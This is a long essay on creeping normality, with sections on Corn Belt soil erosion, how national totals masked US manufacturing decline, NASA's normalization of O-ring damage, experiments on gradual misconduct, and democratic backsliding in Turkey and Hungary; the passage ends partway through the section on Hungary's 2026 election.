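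Even a fixed baseline would have made things look better than they were, because every recent harvest is far larger than the harvest of 1935. The loss appears only when actual harvests are compared with what today's seed and fertilizer would produce on the original soil. A farmer who gets 170 bushels might have had about 181 on that soil, but he has no reason to notice the missing 11 because he has never harvested them.

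Parts of the Piedmont, the hill country between the Appalachians and the Atlantic coastal plain, lost 10 inches or more of topsoil within 30 years. *Soil Erosion a National Menace* (Bennett and Chapline, 1928) reported that farmers there needed 400 to 600 pounds of fertilizer to grow as much cotton as 200 to 250 pounds had once produced. Someone who tracked only the cotton harvest would have missed the decline, because the extra fertilizer made up for the lost soil.

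*The State of Food and Agriculture 2025*, a global report by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, finds the same pattern. It concludes that intensive farming in rich countries keeps yields high by increasingly compensating for degraded land, and that this can hide the damage only temporarily if the degradation continues.

A study in *Nature Food* tried to measure the damage by comparing more than 405,000 squares of cropland around the world (Nordqvist, 2026, *Land degradation is linked to billions in lost farm output*). It looked at the yield gap, the shortfall between what farms produce and what the better farms in similar conditions achieve. Ten percent more degradation was linked to a 1.75% wider gap, and the US Midwest was among the regions with the strongest link. The effect is small. A farm that gets 8 tons per hectare out of an attainable 10 would lose about 35 kilograms per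 hectare. But the estimate leaves out what farmers spend on substitutes to keep their yields up.

### Bennett, the dust and the tolerable loss

Hugh Hammond Bennett, a soil scientist at the Department of Agriculture, wrote most of the 1928 warning about erosion. He had spent years looking at ruined fields, and he thought many farmers did not suspect that erosion was the cause. They assumed their crops had used up the nutrients, and recognized erosion only when patches of clay or rock began to show on the slopes.

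Methods for measuring soil loss existed at the time. For six years, researchers at the Missouri experiment station collected the water and soil that ran off sloping plots. Plowed ground lost 41.2 tons an acre each year, while ground under grass lost less than 0.3. At those rates, 7 inches of soil would last 24 years under the plow and 3,547 years under grass. In Doniphan County, Kansas, surveyors compared plowed slopes with the woodland next to them. Men still living there had helped clear the plowed ground about 40 years earlier. The woodland had 12 to 24 inches of rich soil above the clay, but most of the plowed ground had none.

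Bennett and Chapline's national total was much less reliable. Bennett took the 500 million tons of sediment that rivers carried to the sea each year and added twice that amount for soil deposited along the way. He had no satisfactory data, so he assumed that multiple, and he said that the true amount was obviously far greater.

In 1933 Bennett became head of a new Soil Erosion Service, whose projects included national erosion surveys. Helms (2010), in *Hugh Hammond Bennett and the Creation of the Soil Conservation Service*, describes how dust storms then helped his cause. In May 1934, during a drought on the Great Plains, a cloud of soil from the region passed over Washington and 300 miles out into the Atlantic. In March 1935, while a House subcommittee was holding hearings on a permanent agency, crowds of office workers went to the Mall to see another dust cloud. Congress created the Soil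 Conservation Service that spring.

Yet Bennett's 1933 map of the country's erosion regions had left out the area that became the Dust Bowl, and on the first day of the hearings he had testified mainly about erosion by water. A sudden disaster on the Plains thus brought public money to his campaign against a slow loss happening mostly elsewhere, an effect that years of careful measurements from Missouri had not had.

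All farming moves some soil, so officials set a standard for how much loss was acceptable, called the soil loss tolerance, or T value. For deep soils it is 5 tons per acre per year, which LibreTexts' *Tolerable Soil Loss* converts to about 0.8 mm a year, or an inch in 33 years.

The reasoning behind the standard is inconsistent. According to Penn State Extension's *A Values and T Values*, a tolerable loss, or T value, does not exceed the rate at which soil forms, though that rate is poorly understood. But deep soils have higher T values than shallow ones because erosion takes longer to harm them, even though they don't form any faster. In effect, the standard limits how quickly farmers may deplete the soil. UMass Amherst's *Saving Our Soil* puts the allowed loss in the Midwest, about 1 mm a year, at 25 times the sustainable rate. A field eroding at that limit would lose 300 mm of topsoil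 in a little over three centuries.

Economists have criticized the same number for being too strict. An article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, points out that some deep soils in western Iowa can lose more than 5 tons an acre for many years with no perceptible effect on crops. It argues that a farmer should act when the present value of future losses exceeds that of the cost of preventing them. At 5% interest, a loss of $1,000 fifty years from now is worth about $87 today, so on deep soil it can take many years for prevention to become worth its cost.

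### The case that erosion was overstated

Bennett's successors may have exaggerated the danger of soil erosion. Trimble and Crosson (2000), in *U.S. Soil Erosion Rates*, found that published estimates of the country's yearly cropland erosion ranged from 2 billion to 6.8 billion tons. Almost all of these estimates came from models. The standard equation for erosion by water predicts how much soil moves on a field, but many writers had treated its output as soil that had left the land for good.

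Trimble, a geographer, and Crosson, an economist, proposed checking the models against measured sediment, since soil lost from fields has to end up somewhere. They imagined a valley of 100 square kilometers, mostly cropland eroding at 20 tons per hectare. Even after subtracting the soil that stays on the fields and the soil the river carries off, the flood plain would rise by about 7 cm in ten years, enough to bury the base of small trees. Yet where researchers had measured flood plains, the build-up had slowed. In the 1930s, the sediment that reached streams from one small basin at Coon Creek in Wisconsin, the site of Bennett's first demonstration project, was 123% of the erosion that the equation predicted. In the 1970s it was only 8%. Grist reported that Trimble's long study of the area found that erosion had fallen to 6% of its 1930s rate.

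This is strong evidence that one kind of erosion declined, so Bennett's campaign probably did a lot of good. It is weaker evidence about the hilltops, because soil that a plow drags from the crest of a hill to its foot never reaches a stream. A valley can have clear streams even though its hilltops have lost their topsoil. Government scientists also defended the equation. In *Measurements and Models of Soil Loss Rates* (2000), Nearing, Romkens and colleagues agreed with the two critics only that more field studies would be very useful.

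The two sides disagree less about lost harvests than about how many tons of soil are lost. Trimble and Crosson cited research projecting that erosion at the 1982 rate would cut yields by 2% to 4% over a century. Thaler and his colleagues' figure of a 6% loss in yields over 150 years averages 4% a century.

The loss is small enough that farmers who bought fertilizer and let their hilltops erode may have made a good decision. Spread over the whole study area, $2.8 billion a year comes to roughly $30 an acre. Planting a cover crop, which protects the ground between harvests, costs $40 to $50 an acre, and it would prevent further loss but would not immediately reverse past losses. A volume from the scientific committee SCOPE reviews an earlier study of southern Iowa, which found that reducing erosion to tolerable levels would cost three times what it was worth.

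The argument holds only while the substitutes are cheap and continue to work. Bruno Basso, a soil scientist at Michigan State University, told Mongabay that crops on the worst land cannot take up the nitrogen however much of it farmers apply. The southern Iowa researchers likewise thought that fertilizer could offset lower yields for a short time but could not stop the decline in what the land was capable of producing. And the choice is hard to reverse. A farmer can stop buying fertilizer in any year, but at 0.04 mm a year, 300 mm of soil takes 7,500 years to form. (Grass and reduced tillage can restore organic matter much sooner.)

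Averaging the damage over all the land also makes soil protection look less worthwhile than it is. If all the damage is on the bare third, it costs around $90 an acre there, so cover crops or grass on the hilltops alone might well pay for themselves. Kwang's team estimated that farming without plowing, which farmers already practice on about 40% of the region's cropland, would prevent about 95% of the erosion otherwise expected over the next century.

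### Unnoticed at first, then tolerated

Corn Belt soil passes the four tests for creeping normality better than Rapa Nui's forest does. The loss of topsoil was large, though the loss of harvest was modest. Each year's change was tiny compared with the effects of weather. People could have detected the loss, because prairie remnants, old woodland and experimental plots all preserved a baseline. Bennett's account from the time, which describes farmers who blamed their crops, is evidence that people misjudged the loss, although Bennett was campaigning and did not survey the farmers.

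It is harder to argue that nobody noticed soil loss after 1935, because the country had a federal agency devoted to the problem and some experts were probably exaggerating it. Cates says that farmers already know their eroded hilltops produce less. Many of them rent their land and would not be there to benefit from protecting it. Smithsonian magazine notes that crop insurance pays out on a planted field whether or not its soil could have supported the crop. In these cases, people perceive the change but either accept it or don't act because someone else will bear the loss.

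Tillage, which was stripping soil from the hilltops, is the exception. Officials had accepted a certain amount of erosion, but their models left out tillage, so they did not know how much soil was being lost.

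## Deindustrialization: how national totals hid factory decline

Officials underestimated soil loss in the Corn Belt because their models left out erosion caused by plowing. They had much better data on factory jobs, with monthly counts that go back to 1939. Yet different people have looked at good official figures and concluded that American manufacturing declined slowly, collapsed, or was doing fine.

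In May 1953, 32% of Americans on nonfarm payrolls worked in manufacturing, the highest share outside the Second World War, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The number of factory jobs kept growing until June 1979, when it reached 19.6 million. It then fell gradually to 17.3 million in January 2000, about the same as in early 1966. Over the next ten years a third of those jobs disappeared, leaving 11.5 million. In September 2025 there were 12.7 million, still 26% below the level of 2000, according to FRED's *All Employees, Manufacturing*.

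Someone who followed manufacturing's share of all jobs would have seen nothing unusual after 2000. The share fell from 13.2% at the start of 2000 to 8.4% at the end of 2019, according to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025). The table compares the share's average yearly change before and after 2000.

| Period | Number of factory jobs | Share of all jobs, in percentage points | Share of all jobs, in proportion to its level |
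|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–2000 | +0.1% | −0.40 | −1.9% |
| 2000–2019 | −1.5% | −0.24 | −2.3% |

Before 2000, manufacturing's share of employment fell because other employers were growing. Total employment rose from about 51 million to about 131 million, while the number of factory jobs barely changed. After 2000, the share fell largely because factories cut jobs. A chart of the share shows both periods as one long decline, which is slower in percentage points after 2000 than before.

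Even the number of jobs looked fairly ordinary at first. Factories always lay people off in recessions, and these swings obscure the long-term trend. Manufacturing lost 11% of its jobs between December 1973 and July 1975, then regained them all within three years. So when it lost 17% between July 2000 and August 2003, a reasonable person might have expected another recovery. But the jobs did not come back, and manufacturing employment stayed at 14.2 to 14.3 million through 2006. It had not fully recovered from any recession since 1979, but the earlier shortfalls were much smaller.

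The count of factory jobs also depends on who employs the workers. Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, notes that manufacturing lost about 700,000 jobs between 1989 and 2000, while the number of temporary workers in factories grew by about a million. The statistics count these workers in services because an agency employs them, even if they work on the same assembly line. With them included, factory employment rose by 1.3%, which makes the 1990s look steadier and the later fall more sudden.

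### How computers lifted the total

Many commentators thought the lost jobs were a sign of success. Manufacturing's share of private-sector output, in current dollars, had fallen from 33% in 1953 to 13% in 2016, but its inflation-adjusted output had grown about as fast as that of the rest of the private sector until the recession of 2008. Factories seemed to be making more with fewer people, presumably because machines had replaced workers, as they had on farms. A New York Times reporter wrote in 2016 that "there has been no collapse." David Chavern of the US Chamber of Commerce said the jobs had gone "mostly to a country called 'productivity.'"

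Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, found that most of this growth came from one industry, computers and electronic products, which always made up less than 15% of manufacturing. The reason is how statisticians measure output. They take the dollar value an industry adds to its materials and divide it by a price index to remove inflation, adjusting the index for changes in quality. If buyers will pay 15% more for this year's faster computer, 100 of the new machines count as 115 of the old ones.

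*Measuring Manufacturing* (Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon, 2015) reports that the official price index for microprocessors fell by 52% a year between 1997 and 2011. At that rate, a factory with constant processor sales of $100 million a year would more than double its measured output each year (1/0.48 is about 2.1), even if it shipped the same number of chips and hired no new workers.

Houseman thinks the agencies are right to adjust for quality, since a new computer does much more than an old one. The mistake was to treat the total as a description of the typical factory. A composition effect occurs when a total misleads because its parts are moving differently. For output, the growth of the total is approximately a weighted average:

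growth of the sector = sum of (each industry's share × its growth)

The shares are in current dollars. Suppose one industry makes up a tenth of a sector and grows by 20% a year, while the other nine tenths do not grow at all. The sector then grows by

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0% = 2% a year

After ten years the sector appears 22% larger, although nearly every factory in it produces the same amount as before. The other industries could shrink by 2.2% a year, losing a fifth of their output in a decade, before the total stopped growing. If the fast-growing industry's prices fall about as fast as its measured output rises, its share of the sector's dollar output stays near a tenth, so people don't see it take over the sector.

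The real figures were similar. From 1997 to 2007, computers and electronics made up 10% to 13% of manufacturing and grew by 22% a year, while the rest of manufacturing grew by 1.2% a year. With a share of 11.5%, the formula gives annual growth of 3.6% for all manufacturing, which matches the official figure. Manufacturing therefore seemed to be outpacing the whole economy, which grew by 2.9% a year, even though most of manufacturing was growing less than half as fast as the economy.

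Houseman's longer comparison shows when the distortion began. Each figure in the table is manufacturing's growth as a percentage of private-sector growth. The last column excludes computers from both manufacturing and the private sector.

| Period | As published | Without computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 99% | 94% |
| 1979–2000 | 97% | 45% |
| 2000–2016 | 63% | 12% |

Before 1979, excluding computers made little difference to manufacturing output figures, so for decades analysts could use the total as a fair guide. From 2000 to 2016, output excluding computers grew by only about 0.2% a year.

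State figures had the same problem. Oregon had the fastest-growing manufacturing output in the country between 1997 and 2007, at 15.1% a year, but without computers its growth was 1.1% a year and ranked 25th. Excluding computers also moved Massachusetts from 9th place to 43rd. Houseman and colleagues proposed that agencies publish manufacturing figures without computer-related industries alongside the usual ones.

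### Automation, demand or trade

The correction also weakens the case that automation took the jobs. If an industry's output grows by 3% a year and output per worker grows by 2%, its employment grows by about 1%. So when jobs grow more slowly in manufacturing than elsewhere, the difference must come from slower output growth, faster productivity growth, or both. From 1977 to 2016, manufacturing job growth was about 2.5 percentage points a year lower than job growth elsewhere. In the published figures, faster productivity growth accounts for 85% of that gap. With computers excluded, it accounts for 39%, and slower output growth accounts for the other 61%.

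Much of the measured productivity growth also came from sources other than automation. Computer and chip production had been highly automated for years, and the measured gains came mostly from better designs. The number of vehicles built in the United States fell by nearly 5% a year between 2000 and 2007, while the car industry's official real output rose by about 3.5% a year. Houseman attributes part of the difference to quality adjustment and thinks part may come from companies moving some work abroad.

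Closing a factory can raise average productivity too. If one plant with 100 workers produces $100,000 per worker and another of the same size produces $50,000, the average is $75,000. If imports drive the second plant out of business, the average rises by a third to $100,000, although the first plant produces no more than before. Houseman recounts a study of furniture makers that looked at two very large survivors of Asian competition. One plant had mechanized its finishing and left assembly to the customer. The other, officially a maker of wood furniture, was importing all of its wood furniture from China.

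None of this proves that trade was responsible. Weak demand could slow output growth as easily as imports could, and Houseman herself warns against inferring causes from such accounting. The automation argument also has some support. *The fall of employment in the manufacturing sector* (Hernandez, 2018) summarizes research that found output at least 5% higher than in 2000 and production much more dependent on capital. Comparisons between countries don't settle the matter. Between 1998 and 2014, Germany lost almost 9% of its factory jobs, far less than the United States, but Japan lost a share similar to America's.

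Before 2000, American spending on services grew faster than spending on goods, so changing demand can explain part of the long fall in manufacturing's share. After 2000, spending on goods grew faster, so demand is a poor explanation for the sudden loss of jobs. Automation is also a poor explanation. Productivity did sometimes rise quickly in industries that invested heavily in information technology, but their output fell at the same time. If machines had been making their goods cheaper, these industries should have sold more. There were also too few industrial robots to explain much of the loss.

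Estimates of the factory jobs lost to trade are larger, though they measure different things and partly overlap. One study that Houseman reviews attributes 1.5 million lost jobs between 1995 and 2008 to a rise in the dollar, which made American goods more expensive abroad. Another attributes 13% of the decline between 1993 and 2011 to multinational companies buying parts overseas. Autor and his coauthors attribute about a quarter of the factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2007 to Chinese imports, but they also put the loss at 1.5 to 2 million jobs. These figures are inconsistent, because manufacturing lost 3.4 million jobs in that period. A quarter of that is about 850,000, and 1.5 to 2 million is roughly half.

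The two sides of this argument are often explaining different declines. Changes in demand and productivity probably did most to reduce manufacturing's share of jobs over half a century, while trade probably contributed a great deal to the abrupt fall in the number of manufacturing jobs after 2000.

### What economists expected

In the 1990s, economists generally thought that trade with poor countries would do little harm to American workers. Paul Krugman, who helped to form this consensus, later explained what had gone wrong with it in a column, *What Economists (Including Me) Got Wrong About Globalization* (Krugman, 2019). Researchers had asked how different wages would be if rich countries had not begun to import factory goods from poorer ones. They concluded that wages would be about the same, because these imports equaled only about 2% of rich countries' output. Krugman thinks this conclusion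 was probably correct for the early 1990s.

Krugman lists several things that the consensus missed. Poorer countries' exports of manufactured goods kept growing until they were about three times as large, relative to the world economy, as in the mid-1990s. The models also left out trade deficits. Krugman estimates that the widening American deficit explains more than half of the roughly 20% fall in factory jobs between 1997 and 2005, though only a small part of the longer shift to services. He also says economists made a major mistake by studying broad classes of workers, such as everyone without a college degree, instead of workers in particular industries and towns.

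American officials were similarly untroubled about China joining the World Trade Organization, which it did in 2001. President Bill Clinton argued in March 2000 that the deal was economically a one-way street, because China would open its markets while the United States kept its own as open as they already were. He described the tariffs accurately, as American tariffs on Chinese goods had been low since 1980. But according to research by Pierce and Schott that Houseman describes, the deal removed the threat of a sudden tariff increase, which made it safer to build factories in China for the American market. A forecast based only on tariff changes would have missed this effect.

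Krugman argues in partial defense that nobody could have known how fast trade would grow. The record mostly supports him. According to *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), China supplied 0.7% of the manufactured goods Americans bought in 1991, 2.0% in 2000 and 7.9% in 2007. In 2000, a forecaster who extended the trend in a straight line would have expected about 3% by 2007, and one who assumed compound growth would have expected about 4.5%, both far too low. It was easier to foresee where the losses would fall. Earlier studies had already found that imports cost workers their jobs in exposed industries and regions, that people laid off in mass closures tended to have permanently lower earnings, and that less-educated workers seldom left depressed areas.

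### The losses in particular places

Two million jobs is about 1.5% of American employment in 2000, so even the highest estimate of the damage from China looks modest nationally. But people lose jobs in particular towns. A 2013 study by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson made this visible by comparing commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. The researchers first measured how exposed each zone was to Chinese competition. Their later papers define exposure this way:

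exposure = sum of (each industry's share of local jobs × growth of Chinese imports in that industry)

Import growth is measured as a share of the American market for the product. If Chinese furniture imports grow by 30% of that market, furniture adds 6 percentage points to the exposure of a town with a fifth of its jobs in the industry, and nothing to the exposure of a town with no furniture jobs.

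Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything, which would hide the harm to factory jobs. The researchers therefore used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the increase caused by China's own rise. They then compared changes in employment in more and less exposed places. In this first study, they attributed about a quarter of the fall in factory employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports.

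Their 2025 follow-up, written with two more coauthors, used records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. More than a third of factory workers lived in places that suffered a shock at least that large. Job figures are percentages of the working-age population in 2000, with standard errors in parentheses.

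| Effect on the exposed place | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −0.8 (0.2) | −1.4 (0.2) |
| Other jobs | +0.5 (0.6) | +3.5 (1.0) |
| All jobs | −0.3 (0.6) | +2.1 (1.0) |
| Share of working-age people employed, in points | −1.4 (0.6) | −1.0 (0.6) |

Factory work employed 10.6% of working-age adults in 2000, so a loss of 1.4 points is about one factory job in seven. Those jobs never returned. But after 2010 other employers in the exposed places grew quickly, mainly in health care, education, shops and restaurants, and by 2019 these places had gained more jobs than they had lost.

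Most of the workers had not recovered. The new jobs, many of them poorly paid, went largely to people who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job. Factory workers in exposed places moved away less often than similar workers elsewhere, contrary to what most models predict, and relatively few moved into the growing local industries. By 2019 their employment rate was almost as high as that of factory workers from less exposed places, but they still earned less. Workers who had started in the bottom third of earners did worst, while those who had started in the top third had recovered most of their losses.

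This is another composition effect, because the total counts jobs regardless of who holds them. An exposed place could have more jobs but a lower employment rate because its population grew faster than its number of jobs. The 2019 estimates for all jobs and the employment rate are less certain than those for factory jobs. The gain in all jobs is only about twice its standard error, and the estimate of the remaining fall in the employment rate is too imprecise to rule out a full recovery.

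The method has a larger limitation, which Autor and colleagues acknowledge. Because it measures how much worse exposed places did than others, it can't detect anything that affected every place equally, such as any benefit to factories everywhere from cheap Chinese parts or to all Americans from lower prices. So these studies are strong evidence about how the damage was distributed, but weaker evidence about the national total.

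In the early 2000s, a boom in house building supported employment while factories were closing. Houseman cites research showing that this also hid part of the damage until the boom ended.

### Small gains for many and large losses for some

Imports from China made many goods cheaper, which benefited far more people than lost their jobs. *Leave Zombies Be* (Krugman, 2016) also stresses the importance of higher incomes for hundreds of millions of people who were once very poor. Most of them live outside the United States, so American statistics leave them out. Equitable Growth's *Globalization*, a reply to an earlier version of Krugman's argument, rejects his suggestion that the surge in trade threatened the position of blue-collar Americans.

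The harm was severe where it occurred. In exposed areas, more children grew up in poor, single-parent households, and more working-age adults died, mainly men from drug overdoses. A national total can conceal such losses. Suppose cheaper goods save each of 100 million households $100 a year, while a million workers each lose $8,000 a year. The country gains a net $2 billion a year, but each of those workers loses 80 times as much as a typical household gains.

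An economist in the 1990s could have favored both the trade and using some of the gain to compensate the workers. But a policymaker who saw only the national total would have had little reason to think that anyone needed much help.

### Which failure this was

In *The Deindustrialization of America* (1982), the economists Barry Bluestone and Bennett Harrison argued that companies were pulling investment out of basic industry and abandoning the communities that depended on it. *The 1980's* (Plunkert, 1990), published by the government's labor statisticians, noted that many manufacturing industries had never recovered from the recessions at the start of the decade. But the national count of manufacturing jobs was only 4% lower in January 2000 than in January 1982, and anyone who relied on that count might have called Bluestone and Harrison's book a false alarm.

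Factory closures were hard to miss after 2000. Between 2000 and 2014 the number of manufacturing establishments fell by more than 78,000, or 22%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Wages Annual Averages, 2007* reported that factories had cut more jobs than they created in 34 of the previous 40 quarters. Manufacturing employment fell by 5% to 7% in each of the three years after 2000, according to the Bureau's annual averages. The job losses themselves therefore fail one of the tests for creeping normality, which requires each year's change to be small compared with normal fluctuations.

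Many experts knew about the lost jobs and accepted them, partly because the published total for manufacturing output looked misleadingly strong. They did not see how weak most manufacturing had become or how long the local damage would last.

Creeping normality probably helped hide the decline. People can get used to a steady trend as well as a fixed level, and by 2000 manufacturing's share of jobs had been falling for almost fifty years, so people expected it to keep falling. Houseman found that many analysts saw even the losses of the 2000s as part of this long-term trend, although the number of manufacturing jobs had never before fallen so far without recovering.

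Policymakers had more of a choice. In *Globalization's Wrong Turn* (2019), the economist Dani Rodrik argues that in the 1990s they deliberately put domestic economies at the service of the world economy. But they underestimated the harm to particular towns, so the outcome was not an informed choice. The United States eventually responded with tariffs in 2018 and 2019, but Autor and colleagues report that the promised factory jobs did not appear and consumer prices rose. By then, many of the workers who had lost the most were close to retirement.

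## Institutional decay: how small accepted steps add up

Misleading totals helped to hide the damage to American factory towns, but an institution can decay even when every step is publicly recorded. People accept each step because it is legal, follows a precedent or does no visible harm, and then judge the next step against it.

Let x be how far conduct has moved from the original standard, and c the largest move that people will let pass. If they compare each step with the last, they accept it whenever

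x(t) − x(t−1) ≤ c

and after n steps conduct can have moved by n × c. If they compare it with the original standard, they accept it only when

x(t) − x(0) ≤ c

and conduct can never move by more than c. An office that tolerates reports a day later than last year's may, after thirty years, be getting them a month late. People who use the first rule have a baseline that resets completely after every step. The second rule has a cost too, since an organization that never left its first standard could not learn from experience.

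### Challenger: how damage became normal

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called one version of this process the normalization of deviance. Her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger popularized the term, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed.

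Engineers first found an eroded O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any erosion, so they looked for the cause, made a repair, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the remaining risk and launched again. They went through this procedure repeatedly. But once a shuttle had returned with a certain amount of damage, engineers treated that amount as acceptable and judged the next case against it instead of against the original design.

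Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the pattern of damage made this easier. After a flight with damage, the next often had less or none, so the engineers believed they had solved the problem. When damage exceeded what they had accepted, the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually they found damage so often that they took it to mean the joint was working as predicted. Every safe return strengthened this belief, though 24 safe returns are weaker evidence than they seem. If each flight had carried a 1 in 25 risk of disaster, the chance of completing 24 safely would have been about 38%.

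On the eve of the launch, engineers warned about the cold but did not have enough data to persuade the managers. Past flights had produced useful data, but nobody had analyzed the full flight history in time. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found heat damage to O-rings on all four earlier flights with joints at 63°F or below, and on only three of the twenty warmer ones.

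Vaughan rejects the idea that middle managers hid bad news from their superiors. Everyone at NASA knew about the erosion, but senior officials depended on the project engineers to tell them how serious it was, and the formal reviews passed the engineers' conclusions upward. NASA also had a schedule to keep, so it would stop flights for an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to thoroughly study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

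After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA began to record all anomalies so that it could track problems over time. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia in a similar way. Insulating foam had been breaking off and hitting shuttles for years, and this time a piece fatally damaged the wing. A few days after the loss, the program manager held up a piece of foam and doubted that it was the cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it." The agency had better records than in 1986, but its safety offices still got their money from the programs they were supposed to check.

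At NASA, then, people saw the damage and accepted it. It is harder to say how dangerous such acceptance usually is, because Vaughan's evidence comes from two disasters. Shuttles had anomalies in many parts on every mission, and NASA presumably accepted many that never hurt anyone.

### Experiments on gradual misconduct

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported four experiments on whether people accept misconduct more readily when it worsens gradually. Bazerman no longer stands by the results.

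In the first experiment, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar containing about $10 in pennies. In each of 16 rounds, they approved or rejected an estimate of the amount. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was within 10% of the true amount. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved. One time in ten, a computer checked the estimate and fined them $5 if it was off by more than 10%. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round to the same $14. From round 11 on, both groups judged identical estimates. Approving one earned 56 cents but carried an expected fine of 50 cents, so a participant who knew it was false had little to gain.

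The table gives the share of these inflated estimates that participants approved in each experiment.

| Experiment | People | How approvers earned money | Gradual rise | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | By approving estimates | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (rounds 11 and 12 only) | 74 | By approving estimates | 43% | 12% |
| 3, first half | 73 | By approving estimates | 56% | 32% |
| 3, second half | 75 | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
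| 4 | 65 | By judging accuracy correctly | 19% | 3% |

In the second experiment, participants also made their own estimates in the last four rounds and earned money only for accurate ones. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others $10.23. The first group's view of the jar had shifted, but by much less than the $4 they had been willing to approve. Taken at face value, this suggests that many people approved figures they did not quite believe. The difference between the groups could also come from practice, since the second group had ten accurate rounds to learn what $10 in pennies looks like and the first had hardly any.

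In February 2025 Bazerman wrote that a direct replication of one representative study had failed and that he had lost faith in the paper's claims. He posted this on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers. He added that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he himself had never had the raw data. Harvard University dismissed Gino in May 2025 after a scandal over fraudulent data in a different paper. She maintains her innocence, as Bazerman notes in his book *Inside an Academic Scandal*.

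Other experiments have tested whether small offenses lead people to commit larger ones themselves, with conflicting results. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) reports that people can commit increasingly serious offenses as they find ways to excuse their behavior. But in four experiments described in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came abruptly than when they had committed minor forms first. Laboratory evidence that gradual steps make misconduct easier to accept is therefore weak, and support for the idea comes mainly from histories such as NASA's.

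### Elected governments that weaken their own checks

Democratic backsliding is the weakening or removal, by the state, of the institutions that sustain a democracy. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) describes how backsliding has changed since the Cold War. Successful coups against democracies and open fraud on election day became rare. "Executive aggrandizement," in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one, has become more common. These leaders use legal means such as referendums and acts of parliament, so they can present each change as the will of the voters.

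Turkey is one of Bermeo's examples. In 2010 the government of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan passed two dozen constitutional changes in a single referendum, one of which let the president name 14 of the 17 Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over the body that appoints and disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts. Many of the early changes weakened military and civilian elites who were not very democratic, so even critics saw some good in them. Haggard and Kaufman (2021) compare 16 countries in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* and argue that incremental abuses divide and disorient the opposition.

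Early steps can look harmless partly because other checks remain. Suppose a court, a prosecutor and the press would each independently stop a certain abuse 70% of the time. All three would miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the government takes over the court, the abuse succeeds 9% of the time. If it then takes over the prosecutor's office, the figure rises to 30%, and once it controls the press as well, to 100%. Each step removes an equally effective check, but the first adds about 6 percentage points to the abuse's chance of success and the last adds 70. Someone who judged the first step by its immediate effect could fairly call it minor.

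### Hungary's legal revolution

Hungary under Viktor Orbán is the standard case. In 2010 his party, Fidesz, won 68% of the seats in parliament with 53% of the vote, and a single two-thirds vote was enough to amend the constitution. Kim Lane Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) describes what followed. In 2010 the government changed how parliament chose constitutional judges. In 2011 it enlarged the Constitutional Court, passed a new constitution that only its own side supported, and rewrote the election law. A lower retirement age for judges took effect in 2012. Fidesz gained control of the Constitutional Court in about three years, and of other independent bodies soon after.

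Scheppele's main argument is that rules which are acceptable individually can be toxic in combination. Democracies legitimately differ in how they choose judges, draw districts and set terms of office, so a government can defend almost any single rule by pointing to another country that has it. She has used the term "Frankenstate" for a state assembled from reasonable parts that do harm because of how they interact. The table lists four changes, with a possible defense of each and their effect in combination.

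| Change | Possible defense | Effect alongside the others |
|---|---|---|
| More judges on the Constitutional Court, and a new right for individuals to bring complaints | More cases require more judges | Fidesz appointees gained control of the court |
| Lower retirement age for judges | Retirement ages are an ordinary policy choice | Nearly half of the lower-court presidencies fell vacant |
| Longer terms for heads of public bodies | Long terms protect officials from politicians | Loyalists would stay on after an election defeat |
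| Most seats decided in single districts | Several old democracies elect parliaments this way | Fidesz could win two thirds of the seats with less than half the vote |

A reviewer who checked each law against foreign examples could have approved all four. The court's enlargement was especially hard to judge, because critics couldn't tell whether the government was packing the court or giving it the staff it needed. Delay also helped the government, because the European Union's highest court didn't rule against the change in the retirement age until November 2012, and by then new judges held many of the posts.

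Yet Hungary is a poor example of slow change. Orbán's government replaced the constitution within a year of taking office and passed thousands of pages of new law in its first term, which Scheppele calls a revolution. European institutions objected early. By contrast, she notes, Erdoğan and Russia's Vladimir Putin had governed for years before it was clear that they planned to change the structure of the state. Hungary's steps were small in the sense that each seemed defensible on its own, and the people who misjudged them were mainly those who considered each step separately.

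### What the 2026 election showed about reversal

Fidesz won two thirds of the seats again in 2014, 2018 and 2022. Scheppele (2026) explains in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* that some rural districts had as few as 30,000 voters, while some urban ones had as many as 90,000. A vote in the smallest districts therefore counted about three times as much as one in the largest, and Fidesz was strong in the countryside. In 2022, Scheppele argued that Orbán could neutralize the opposition whatever strategy it adopted.

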